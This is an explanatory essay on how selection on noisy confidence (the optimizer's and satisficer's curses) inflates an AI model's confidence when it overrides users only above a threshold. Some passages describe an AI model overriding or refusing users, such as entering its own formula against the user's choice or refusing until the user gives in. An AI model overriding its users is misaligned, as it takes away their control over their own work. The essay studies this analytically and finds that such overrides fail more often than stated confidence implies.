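# The optimizer's curse when an AI overrides users only above a confidence threshold

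## What it means for an AI to override a user only when very sure

AI assistants sometimes reach an answer that conflicts with what their user has said or asked for. Under a simple threshold rule, the assistant goes along with the user unless it estimates that its probability of being right is above some high figure, say 90%. The rule's weakness is that these estimates contain errors. Acting only on high estimates may select a disproportionate number of cases in which the estimate was too high, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Overrides would then fail more often than the assistant's confidence implies.

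### A dispute over a spreadsheet

Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant to fill in a spreadsheet column headed "Markup". The owner's formula divides profit by selling price, but the assistant defines markup as profit divided by cost. For an item that costs 80 and sells for 100, the owner's formula gives 20% and the assistant's gives 25%. The assistant points this out, and the owner replies that the formula is right. Most textbooks would side with the assistant, but the owner may have a reason that never came up in the conversation, such as that their accountant has used the heading that way for years. This is a dispute because the two answers differ, so the assistant could override the owner.

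The assistant has roughly four options. It can comply without further comment, comply but repeat its objection (perhaps in a note beside the column), refuse and leave the column empty, or enter its own formula, which is an override. A refusal that lasts until the owner gives in is also an override, because the assistant is insisting on its own answer.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), a paper on how much agency artificial teammates should have, includes an example of the last option: a writing assistant corrects a critical error in a legal document even after the user has dismissed the suggestion. The rules that AI companies publish for their chat assistants tend to favor deferring to the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers almost exactly the spreadsheet case. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that the company's model Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice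 its concerns but should attempt the fix the user's way. OpenAI revised its rulebook, the Model Spec, in October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation, together with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to disputes, under which the model may raise consequences that the user overlooked but may not act as if the user has agreed just because it guesses they eventually will.

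So the AI would probably give the owner the formula they asked for and state its objection. The case for overriding is stronger when compliance can hurt someone. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), an early attempt to formalize the question, gives the example of a self-driving car that should yield to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch on manual driving by accident. In a scenario from *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for robots that can refuse orders, a supervisor asks a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. One of the simple policies in that benchmark is a threshold rule under which the robot refuses whenever its estimate of the risk exceeds a fixed number. But refusing also has a drawback. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, models an assistant that can overrule a human leader to prevent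 harm, and finds "safety traps" in which the system avoids harm indefinitely but never achieves what the human wanted.

Many machine refusals have nothing to do with being right. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) gives examples that include a robot with an empty battery, a robot taxi that will not break the law and a bot that declines to send phishing emails. A confidence threshold helps little in such cases. It suits disputes where one answer can later turn out to be correct, such as disputes over the dose of a drug or the formula for a column.

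### Where the 90% comes from

The threshold follows from two costs. Let W be the cost of a wrong override, in which the AI acts on its own answer and the user was right. Let M be the cost of wrongly deferring, in which the AI follows the user although its own answer was right. Let p be the probability that the AI's answer is right. Overriding costs W with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)W. Deferring costs M with probability p, so its expected cost is pM. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

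(1 − p)W < pM, which rearranges to p > W/(W + M).

If a wrong override is nine times as bad as a wrong deferral, then W = 9, M = 1 and the threshold is 9/10, or 90%. At p = 0.95 an override has an expected cost of 0.45 and deferring has one of 0.95, so the AI should override. At p = 0.8 the figures are 1.8 and 0.8, and it should defer. Only the ratio of the costs matters. Equal costs put the threshold at 50%, and a ratio of 99 to 1 puts it at 99%. (When both answers can be wrong, W has to stand for the extra harm of acting on the AI's wrong answer instead of the user's.)

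*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) uses the same arithmetic to get language models to admit ignorance. It proposes that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, which equals the ratio of W to M above.

Someone has to choose W and M, and they can differ between disputes of the same type. An assistant that raises a patient's dose against the doctor's order risks a different injury from one that lowers it. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) makes the point for an automatic classifier that can pass cases to a human reviewer. Because a false alarm and a miss cause different losses, the best rule needs a separate threshold for each predicted label, even with a perfect reviewer.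 When the reviewer can err, the rule must also account for the losses from those errors. The paper's proof that its rule is optimal requires the probability estimate to be calibrated. The threshold for overrides requires this too, because the p in its formula is the real chance of being right, and the AI has only an estimate of it.

### Where a language model's confidence comes from

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods for estimating a language model's confidence in medical consultations. It groups them by whether they use token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, or agreement among repeated answers. A fourth approach uses probes, which read the model's internal state.

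A model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens and correcting for length gives a score. This score measures how likely the wording is, so a false statement can score high. *Certainty robustness* (2026) notes that token probabilities reflect what sounds plausible given the training data. They also depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, keeping every answer fixed and changing only the text in front of it. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Accuracy was the same in both cases, but a threshold of 50%, for example, would block most overrides under the first measurement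 and allow many under the second.

The most direct way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its full response and asks for a number from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) asks the model whether the proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability it assigns to the token for "true". *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) instead offers ten verbal bands, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The top band runs from 0.9 to 1.0, so a 90% threshold would treat all answers in it the same, whether their real chance of being right was 91% or 99.9%.

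A model's stated confidence can say almost nothing about whether it is right. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Kim and Kang report that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, given a minimal prompt, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. When the models rated answers given to them, their stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong ones. It also tended to favour the model's own wrong answers, which is a problem if it is used to settle disagreements between the model and a user.

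Confidence can be measured by asking the model the same question several times and taking the share of responses that give the most common answer. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) samples four responses per question by default and 32 for AIME, a mathematics competition, then averages the stated confidence among the responses that give the most common answer. The share is noisy when there are few samples. If a model would give a certain answer 80% of the time in the long run, four samples will all give that answer with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%, and the measured share will then be 100%. With 32 samples, the share exceeds 90% only about 9% of the time. More sampling reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes consistently.

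A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations to predict whether an answer is right. In the small models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, probes separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well on the same items where stated confidence did hardly better than chance. But a probe learns from a limited set of labelled examples, and its errors may be larger on other material.

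An AI can also decide without reporting a separate confidence number. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains models to answer or abstain according to a confidence target in the prompt, without an outside rule to convert confidence into a decision. The paper describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues in which the model failed to learn distinct behaviours for different targets. Even when such training works, the model still has to judge whether it meets the target, and that judgment can be wrong in the same ways as an explicit estimate.

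### Calibration, ranking and selective error

If an AI gives its own answer 90% confidence in each of a hundred disputes, and about 90 of those answers are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 75 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration depends on the set of cases, so an AI that is calibrated on trivia questions may be badly calibrated on drug doses. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that, before the paper's calibration training, the sampling method had an average calibration error of about 18 percentage points on material like the training data and about 31 on other material.

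That average is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the cases into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the fraction of right answers, then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. They need the correct answers to do this. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that a model cannot compute its own correctness without some external source of truth, even when measuring only how often it gets one question right over many attempts.

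ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low. This matters for overrides because too low a confidence makes an assistant defer needlessly, while too high a confidence makes it overrule people who were right. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token score had almost the same average ECE in both contexts, 0.309 and 0.308, although it was mostly too low after the bare question and too high in all 20 combinations of model and question set after the original prompt. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide errors in the cases above the threshold, which are often few. Suppose there are 500 disputes. In 450 of them, the AI's confidence is 60% and it is right 60% of the time. In the other 50, its confidence is 95% but it is right in only 40, or 80%. The ECE is only 0.015, but every override comes from the group of 50, and one in five of those overrides is wrong.

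Calibration is also different from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AI that is right 70 times in 100 and always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. With a 90% threshold it would never override anyone. If the same AI instead reported 99% for its 70 right answers and 95% for its 30 wrong ones, its ranking would be perfect, with an AUROC of 1, but all 100 answers would clear the threshold and 30 of the overrides would be wrong. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains models directly for good ranking instead of calibration, so that they answer only when likely to be right. Good ranking is enough when someone can raise the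 threshold until few enough errors pass, but a threshold calculated from how bad each kind of error is works only if the confidence numbers themselves are right.

For the people an AI overrides, the important quantity is the selective error, which is the share of answers passing the threshold that are wrong. Luo and colleagues call it selective risk and pair it with coverage, the share of cases that pass. If the AI is calibrated on the disputes to which the rule applies, the threshold limits its selective error. Answers at 92% confidence are wrong 8% of the time and answers at 97% are wrong 3% of the time, so any mixture of answers above 90% is wrong less than 10% of the time. Luo and colleagues give the same result for a threshold of 0.8, where perfect calibration keeps the error rate below 0.2.

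Raising the threshold normally lowers the selective error, provided that confidence ranks answers better than chance. Suppose an assistant's overrides fail 30% of the time with a threshold of 50%, 15% with one of 90% and 8% with one of 99%. Each stricter threshold is safer, but the confidence implied failure rates below 50%, 10% and 1%. The actual rate is within that limit at the first threshold, 1.5 times the limit at the second and eight times the limit at the third. The harder question is whether the answers that pass a threshold are wrong more often than their stated confidence implies. The implied error rate is the average of one minus the confidence over those answers. If the actual rate is higher, we also need to know how much of the excess comes from the selection itself and how much from other causes, such as training that leaves a model overconfident on everything.

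The excess confidence can turn a sensible rule into a harmful one. In the 50 disputes described earlier, the AI's confidence was 95% and its real accuracy was 80%, with W = 9 and M = 1. By the AI's own estimate, each override lowers the expected loss from 0.95 to 0.45. At the real accuracy, the expected loss is 1.8 for overriding and 0.8 for deferring, so each override the rule permits raises the expected loss by 1.

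## The winner's curse, the optimizer's curse and the satisficer's curse

Estimates can be right on average over all cases and still be too high on average for the cases someone selects because of them. This effect has three names, one for each of three ways of selecting cases.

| | Who selects | From what | Rule | Equivalent for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's curse | An auctioneer | Rival bids for one item | Take the highest bid | Using the highest of several models' confidence in the same answer |
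| Optimizer's curse | A decision-maker | Several options | Take the option with the highest estimate | Pressing the strongest of several objections |
| Satisficer's curse | A decision-maker | A single option | Accept it if its estimate exceeds a threshold | Overriding the user when confidence exceeds 90% |

An override rule is subject to the satisficer's curse, in the last row. Economists and decision analysts have studied the other two curses for longer, and much of what they found also applies here.

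### The winner's curse

In the early 1960s the oil company Atlantic Refining won almost every drilling lease it bid on at a sale in the Gulf of Mexico. It had overbid, and the purchases strained its budget for a couple of years, according to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Three of the company's researchers, Ed Capen, Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell, studied the problem and in 1971 published *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, which introduced the term "winner's curse".

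Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains an argument by Capen, Clapp and Campbell. In a common-value auction, a lease is worth the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate that value, and their estimates are right on average, but some are too high and some too low. Companies with higher estimates tend to bid more, so the winner is often the company whose experts overestimated the most. The problem gets worse with more bidders. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a company should feel "ill" after winning a lease against 50 others.

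Thaler counts it as a winner's curse whether the winner loses money or makes a smaller profit than it expected. The milder version matters for overrides too, since an AI's overrides can do more good than harm overall and still fail more often than its confidence implies.

Selection can outweigh a bias in the opposite direction. Thaler describes 48 auctions in which Max Bazerman and William Samuelson sold business students jars of coins and similar objects, each worth $8. The students' average guess at the value was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Similarly, an AI could be underconfident across all its disputes with users but overconfident in the ones where it overrides them.

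Evidence from real lease sales is harder to interpret. In one analysis that Thaler cites, 62% of 1,223 Gulf leases were dry and companies lost money on average. Another analysis of the same sales used different assumptions about prices and discount rates, and found that companies made profits. Even so, 12 of the 18 main bidders would have earned more by bidding less. According to *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, economists have often argued hotly over whether the curse exists.

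A bidder who understands the winner's curse estimates what the lease is likely to be worth if its bid wins, and lowers the bid to match. Atlantic's researchers recommended bidding about 30% of the estimated value. Other bidders don't lower their bids enough. In experiments by John Kagel and Dan Levin, small groups of bidders made about 65% of the profit that a model of rational bidding predicted. Larger groups, typically of six or seven, lost money because they bid more aggressively when they should have bid more cautiously.

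### The optimizer's curse

The same thing can happen to a decision-maker who has no rivals. In 1984 J. Richard Harrison and James March named the difference between a choice's expected and actual results "postdecision surprise". As Thaler summarizes their result, outcomes will systematically fall short of expectations when a decision involves great uncertainty or many alternatives. His example is a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates it interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely that person is to fall short of its expectations.

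Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its current name and a general proof in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They consider n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. An option's true value is the expected value an analyst would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. For an AI in a dispute, the counterpart is the probability it would assign to being right if it could analyze its information completely.

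The proof assumes that the estimates are unbiased given the truth:

E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every option i.

Unbiasedness means that if many analysts studied the same option and made independent errors, their estimates would average out to its true value. Calibration instead means that, across all the cases that receive the same estimate, the true values average out to that estimate.

Let k be the option with the highest estimate, which the decision-maker chooses, and let m be the option that is truly best. Then

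Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₖ ≥ Vₘ − μₘ.

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, so Vₖ is at least Vₘ. The second holds because m is truly best, so μₘ is at least μₖ. The true values alone determine which option is m, so Vₘ − μₘ averages zero over the errors. The chosen option's overestimate, Vₖ − μₖ, is never smaller, so it averages zero or more. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that the average is exactly zero only if the decision-maker is certain to choose m.

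The proof works because the errors affect which option is chosen as k. An option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate happens to be too high. The errors don't have to be independent or normally distributed.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, and a decision-maker who picks it will be disappointed by that amount on average. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their figures of 0.56 for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With 30 options, the expected disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Each extra option adds less disappointment than the one before.

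Equal true values are the worst case, because then even perfect estimates couldn't separate the options. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. As the spacing Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figures first published for this case. The expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, at a spacing of one standard deviation, and 0.21, not 0.05, at a spacing of two. The wrong figures match the gap between the highest estimate and the true value of the best option, but disappointment depends on the true value of the option chosen. Ben-Haim's notes still contain the old table. At a spacing of one, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, so the corrected figure shows that the overestimate can remain large even when most choices are right.

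The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options share errors. Suppose two options have the same true value and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks an overestimated option whenever there is one. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average overestimate is zero.

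Other statisticians reached the same idea at about the same time. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu wrote a 2007 paper, "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. Smith and Winkler studied one choice among many options, while Gelman and his coauthors studied many choices between two options. When the decision-maker picks the option with the higher estimated payoff each time, the average of the chosen estimates overstates how well the whole policy will do.

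Disputes have this two-option form, since the AI can either override or defer. Gelman stresses that the curse need not involve bad decisions, because the decision-maker may have chosen as well as the information allowed and merely expect too much from the choices. This is less reassuring for an override rule, because the rule compares an estimate with a fixed number.

### The satisficer's curse

To satisfice is to accept an option that is good enough without looking for the best one. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) is named for the overvaluation that occurs when a decision-maker chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimated value exceeds a positive threshold. This can happen without an auction or a list of alternatives.

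The simplest form of the effect takes only a few lines to prove, and it holds whether or not the threshold is positive. Let x be an option's true value, e the error in its estimate and t the threshold. The error averages zero for this value of x. The option passes when x + e > t, or equivalently when e > t − x. Every error that leads to a pass is therefore larger than every error that leads to a fail, and the average error must be higher among passes than among fails. But the two averages, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, have to add up to zero:

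P(pass) × E[e | pass] + P(fail) × E[e | fail] = E[e] = 0.

If the higher average were zero or negative, the lower one would be negative and the sum would be below zero. So the higher one is positive:

E[e | x + e > t] > 0.

The only exceptions are options that always pass, whose average error stays at zero, and options that never pass, which have no errors to average.

The size of the overestimate depends on where the true value lies. The following figures are for normally distributed errors, with distances and errors in standard deviations of the noise.

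| True value | Share of estimates that pass | Average error among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 above the threshold | 97.7% | 0.06 |
| 1 above the threshold | 84.1% | 0.29 |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 1 below the threshold | 15.9% | 1.53 |
| 2 below the threshold | 2.3% | 2.37 |

Options whose true value is well above the threshold pass even without a positive error, so their estimates are barely inflated. Options whose true value is below it pass only when the error is large and positive. The more disputes an AI has in which its true chance of being right is below the threshold, the more inflated its confidence in its overrides will be.

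Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time in a certain kind of dispute. Because its confidence estimate is noisy, it reports 65%, 80% or 95% equally often, regardless of whether its answer is right. These reports average 80%, so they have no overall bias. But if the threshold is 90%, the AI overrides users only when it reports 95%. At that confidence, 5% of its overrides should be wrong, but 20% are. Noise and a threshold are enough to produce this gap, which is the same size as the gap in the 50 disputes described earlier.

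The satisficer's curse is the closest match to an override rule because the AI needs only one answer and a threshold to compare its confidence with. It can arise the first time an AI disagrees with a user. It also affects the decision more directly than the optimizer's curse often does. When a decision-maker chooses among similar options with equally noisy estimates, correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers all the estimates but usually leaves the same option on top. Smith and Winkler's correction, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation, can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. With a threshold, lowering the estimate can turn an override into a deferral. In the example above, if the AI corrected its reports of 95% to 80%, it would never override in that kind of dispute.

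Companies face a similar problem when they choose investments. Thaler cites a 1974 paper by Keith Brown on firms that consider many projects and select only a few. The selected projects tend to earn less than projected, even if the projections are unbiased over all the projects considered.

A fixed threshold can also favor noisier estimates. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal warns of a similar bias towards more uncertain charity programs when picking the top-ranked one. Suppose an AI's true chance of being right is equally far below the threshold in disputes about drug doses and spreadsheet formulas, but its estimates of that chance are twice as noisy for doses. If the distance is one standard deviation of the noise for doses, it is two for formulas. The table then gives a pass rate of 15.9% for doses and 2.3% for formulas, so the AI would override users about seven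 times as often on doses, where it judges its own reliability less accurately.

Marks calls the satisficer's curse the most general of the three. The other two also involve a threshold, because an option has the highest estimate exactly when its estimate exceeds the highest of its rivals' estimates. If the errors are independent, the proof above applies to each option in turn. In an auction, the threshold is the highest rival bid. An override rule fixes its threshold in advance, while an auction or a choice among options sets a new one each time, and more rivals push it higher.

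### Picking the strongest of many objections

An AI can face both kinds of selection at once. Suppose an assistant reviews a contract, drafts ten objections to the user's wording, and insists on the one it is most confident in, but only if its confidence is above 90%.

Suppose each objection has an 85% chance of being right, and the assistant's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the assistant drafts one objection, it passes the threshold about 16% of the time, and its average confidence when it passes is 92.6%. If the assistant drafts ten, the strongest passes about 82% of the time, with an average confidence of 93.6%. The extra drafts raise the inflated confidence by only about one percentage point, but they make an unjustified override five times as likely. A user who sees only the strongest objection can't tell whether the assistant drafted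 one or ten.

The number of disputes matters in a different way when an AI applies the threshold to each one separately. An assistant that handles a thousand disputes and overrides in every case above 90% will override more often than one that handles ten, but its average overestimate per override will be the same if the disputes are of the same kind. The extra inflation comes from competition between cases, for example if the assistant may interrupt its user only once a day and saves the interruption for its most confident objection. (When several AIs can each act alone, the most overoptimistic one may act for all of them, an effect called the unilateralist's curse.)

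Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied a system that combines both kinds of selection. A language model writes four new versions of its own instructions and tries each on a small set of test questions. The system keeps the best-scoring version, but only if it beats the current instructions. Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on 600 separate questions. They looked at 72 cases in which the system accepted a new version in the first round, before any earlier selection could affect the comparison. The system overstated the improvement by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 test questions, 3.2 points with 64, and 0.1 points with 256. Their model of selection under noise predicted 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points, although it was several points off for some combinations of language model and task.

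Their mathematical model separates errors that all candidates share from errors specific to each one. In the contract example, if all ten objections rest on the same misreading of a clause, the assistant's confidence in all ten may be too high together. Picking the strongest then adds little inflation, as in Smith and Winkler's example of two estimates that always err together. But a threshold still favors overestimates, because objections pass it more often when the shared error is upward. The assistant can therefore end up with ten objections above 90% that are all wrong for the same reason.

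## When selecting on confidence inflates it, and when it does not

The proofs of the optimizer's and satisficer's curses assume that an estimate's errors average zero for any fixed true value. Under that assumption, estimates selected for exceeding a threshold are too high on average. Tests of an AI's confidence usually check instead whether answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. If the AI's confidence is calibrated in this sense on the cases where it disagrees with users, selecting on that confidence doesn't inflate it.

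### Unbiased and calibrated estimates

Let θ be the AI's real chance of being right in a dispute, meaning the probability it would assign after analyzing its information completely. Let C be the confidence it reports. C is unbiased given the truth if

E[C | θ] = θ,

so that across all disputes in which the real chance is 80%, the reports average 80%. C is calibrated if

E[θ | C] = C,

so that across all disputes in which the AI reports 80%, the real chance averages 80%, and about 80% of the answers are right. Unbiasedness groups disputes by the real chance, which nobody can observe. Calibration groups them by the report.

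An estimate can be unbiased or calibrated without being both. The AI that reported 65%, 80% or 95% at random, in disputes where it was right 80% of the time, was unbiased but not calibrated, since it was right only 80% of the time when it reported 95%. Another AI might have a 60% chance of being right in half its disputes and a 90% chance in the rest, but be unable to tell them apart and always report 75%. It would be calibrated, because 75% of its answers would be right, but biased, because its report would be 15 points too high in half of the disputes and 15 points too low in the others.

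A noisy estimate can't have both properties. Hoff (2013), in *Bayes estimators*, a set of lecture notes, proves this by calculating the average of C × θ in two ways. If C is calibrated, then among disputes with the same C the average of θ is C, so E[Cθ] = E[C²]. If C is unbiased, then among disputes with the same θ the average of C is θ, so E[Cθ] = E[θ²]. If both hold, all three quantities are equal and

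E[(C − θ)²] = E[C²] − 2E[Cθ] + E[θ²] = 0.

A squared error is never negative, so it can average zero only if C equals θ in every dispute (apart from cases with probability zero), which means there is no noise.

The spread of the estimates gives some intuition for why imperfect estimates can't be both unbiased and calibrated. Unbiased estimates are true values plus noise, so they vary more than the true values do. Calibrated estimates vary less, because each one averages over cases that the AI can't tell apart.

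*Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation* (2015) calls the result well known for squared errors, and Bickel and Blackwell had already extended it to other ways of scoring an estimate in *A Note on Bayes Estimates*. So an AI's confidence being "right on average" protects a threshold rule if the average is over different disputes with the same reported confidence, but not if it is over repeated estimates of the same dispute.

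### Why calibrated confidence survives the threshold

Suppose the AI's confidence is calibrated on disputes, and the rule permits an override whenever C exceeds a threshold t. Let R be 1 if the AI's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Calibration means that P(R = 1 | C = c) = c for every confidence level c. Now take any c above t. Anyone who knows that the confidence is c already knows that it is above t, so

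P(R = 1 | C = c, C > t) = P(R = 1 | C = c) = c.

Answers at 95% were right 95% of the time before the selection, and they still are afterwards. Averaging over all the confidence levels that pass gives

P(R = 1 | C > t) = E[C | C > t].

The left side is the share of overrides that are correct, and the right side is their average stated confidence. They are equal at every threshold. A calibrated AI that knows very little about the disputes will rarely report a confidence high enough to pass the threshold.

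*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) defines a stronger property, selective calibration, which holds when a fraction p of the cases that a selection rule accepts at confidence p are right. The proof above shows that ordinary calibration guarantees this when the rule depends only on confidence. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) cautions that selective calibration is a separate goal from accuracy on the accepted cases, and that enforcing it can lower accuracy.

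This is the main objection to applying the optimizer's curse to overrides, and statisticians have argued about a general version of it for decades. In Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior distribution, which describes how likely the possible true values are, and updates it with data to get a posterior distribution. Philip Dawid's 1994 paper, *Selection Paradoxes of Bayesian Inference*, pointed out that the posterior is the same whether the analyst chose a quantity in advance or picked it because it looked extreme. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes his explanation that posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". Classical statisticians insist on a correction for selection. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) describes Dawid's position as the predominant one among Bayesians until recent years.

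Senn illustrates the argument with a simulation of drug screening. He draws the true effects of ten drugs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and adds measurement noise with variance 4. In 500 runs he picks one of the ten drugs at random, and in another 500 he picks the one with the highest measurement. The highest measurements are much higher than the true effects, as the optimizer's curse predicts. But in both groups the expected true effect is about a fifth of the measurement, so a drug that measures 5 has an expected effect of about 1. The theoretical ratio is 0.2, and the simulation gives 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the selected ones. An analyst who divides every measurement by five therefore needs no further correction for having picked the highest.

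*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves the corresponding result for any number of options. If a decision-maker calculates each option's posterior mean from all the data and the correct prior, then chooses the option with the highest one, their average disappointment is zero. These choices are also, on average, at least as good as those based on the raw estimates.

The objection is therefore sound, and it narrows the claim about overrides. Noise and a threshold inflate confidence if the AI takes a noisy estimate at face value, but not if it has already correctly allowed for the noise.

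### How the guarantee can fail

The proof requires calibration at every confidence level above the threshold. Requiring only that average confidence match average accuracy is a much weaker condition, because underconfidence at low levels can cancel out overconfidence at high levels, and the AI overrides users only at high levels.

In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) simulated 100,000 true effects, most of them close to zero, and measured each with noise. For each effect, he calculated a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. When he took the measurements at face value, with no prior information about the effects, the ranges contained the true value in 95.1% of all cases but in only 65.4% of the 932 cases with the most extreme measurements. When he used the correct prior, the ranges contained the true value in 95.3% of those same 932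 cases, so the improvement came entirely from using the prior.

An AI that is calibrated on trivia questions may also not be calibrated on drug doses. Even within one topic, an AI that is calibrated across all its answers may not be calibrated on the ones users dispute, because a user's disagreement is evidence that the AI may be wrong.

The guarantee also fails if the selection uses information that the confidence leaves out. Suppose an AI reports 92% confidence on equal numbers of billing and medication questions, and is right 98% of the time on billing and 86% on medication. It is calibrated over the two topics together. But if the company permits overrides only on medication, 14% of them will fail, although the confidence implies 8%. If the company instead permits overrides only on billing, 2% will fail, so the confidence understates the AI's accuracy.

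An AI would inflate its confidence in an answer if it estimated that confidence ten times and kept the highest estimate. Each estimate could be calibrated by itself, but the highest would not be. Senn (2013), in *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, describes an analyst who makes the same mistake by taking 200 measurements of one treatment, splitting them into ten groups of 20 and using only the group with the highest average. Even a Bayesian has to correct for this selection, because the nine discarded groups contain information about the same treatment.

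An AI could also keep reconsidering a dispute until its confidence passes the threshold. Yekutieli gives a similar example about college admissions. True ability has mean 0 and variance 1, an observed score adds noise with variance 1, and a college admits students who score above 0. For an admitted student who scored 1, the best prediction of true ability is 0.5, the same as without the admission rule. Yekutieli compares this with a case in which every student, however weak, ends up with a score above 0, as would happen if students could retake the test until they passed. The best prediction for a score of 1 is then only 0.10. An AI that can retry until it passes therefore needs a larger correction than one that gets a single attempt at each dispute.

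Picking the strongest of several different objections can have a similar effect. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) studies options whose true values are partly shared, as the merits of ten objections might be if they all depend on the same reading of a contract. In one example with ten options, the noise has four times the variance of the true values, and the errors are independent. The highest estimate is 3.25, a typical result. An analyst who corrects this estimate for noise but ignores the other nine gets 0.65. The right answer, given that it was the highest of ten, is 0.40, because the nine lower estimates suggest that the whole group is weaker than the highest estimate alone would indicate.

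This bias vanishes if the analyst uses all ten estimates when correcting each one. It also vanishes if the true values and the errors are equally correlated across options, and it changes sign if the errors are more correlated than the true values. In that case, a large shared error that pushed up the top estimate would have pushed up the others too. The others came out lower, which makes such an error less likely, so the top option is better than its own noise-corrected estimate.

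All of these results assume that the prior is right. In a remark posted under Senn's 2013 article, Dawid warned that when the data determine which quantity an analyst examines, the result's sensitivity to the prior can be "enormously inflated". *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that people's priors are usually wider than the real distribution, so a Bayesian correction tends to leave some of the bias. An AI whose prior is too wide expects extreme cases, in which it is almost certainly right, to be more common than they are.

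### A worked example

The size of the effect is easiest to calculate in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they still convert back to a valid probability after noise is added. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* uses the same method to add noise to the probabilities in a statistical model.

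Suppose that across an AI's disputes with users, the true log-odds that the AI is right are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its chance of being right is then between 27% and 73% in about two thirds of disputes, and it is right in half of them overall. The AI's estimate of the log-odds equals the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, also with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the AI bases its stated confidence on this estimate without correcting for the noise. The estimated log-odds are unbiased given the true value, and the average stated confidence over all disputes is 50%, the same as the accuracy.

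| Threshold | Share of disputes that pass | Error rate implied by stated confidence | Actual error rate | Actual ÷ implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 38% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 6% | 6.3% | 22% | 3.5 |
| 95% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 17% | 5.2 |
| 99% | 0.06% | 0.7% | 9% | 13 |

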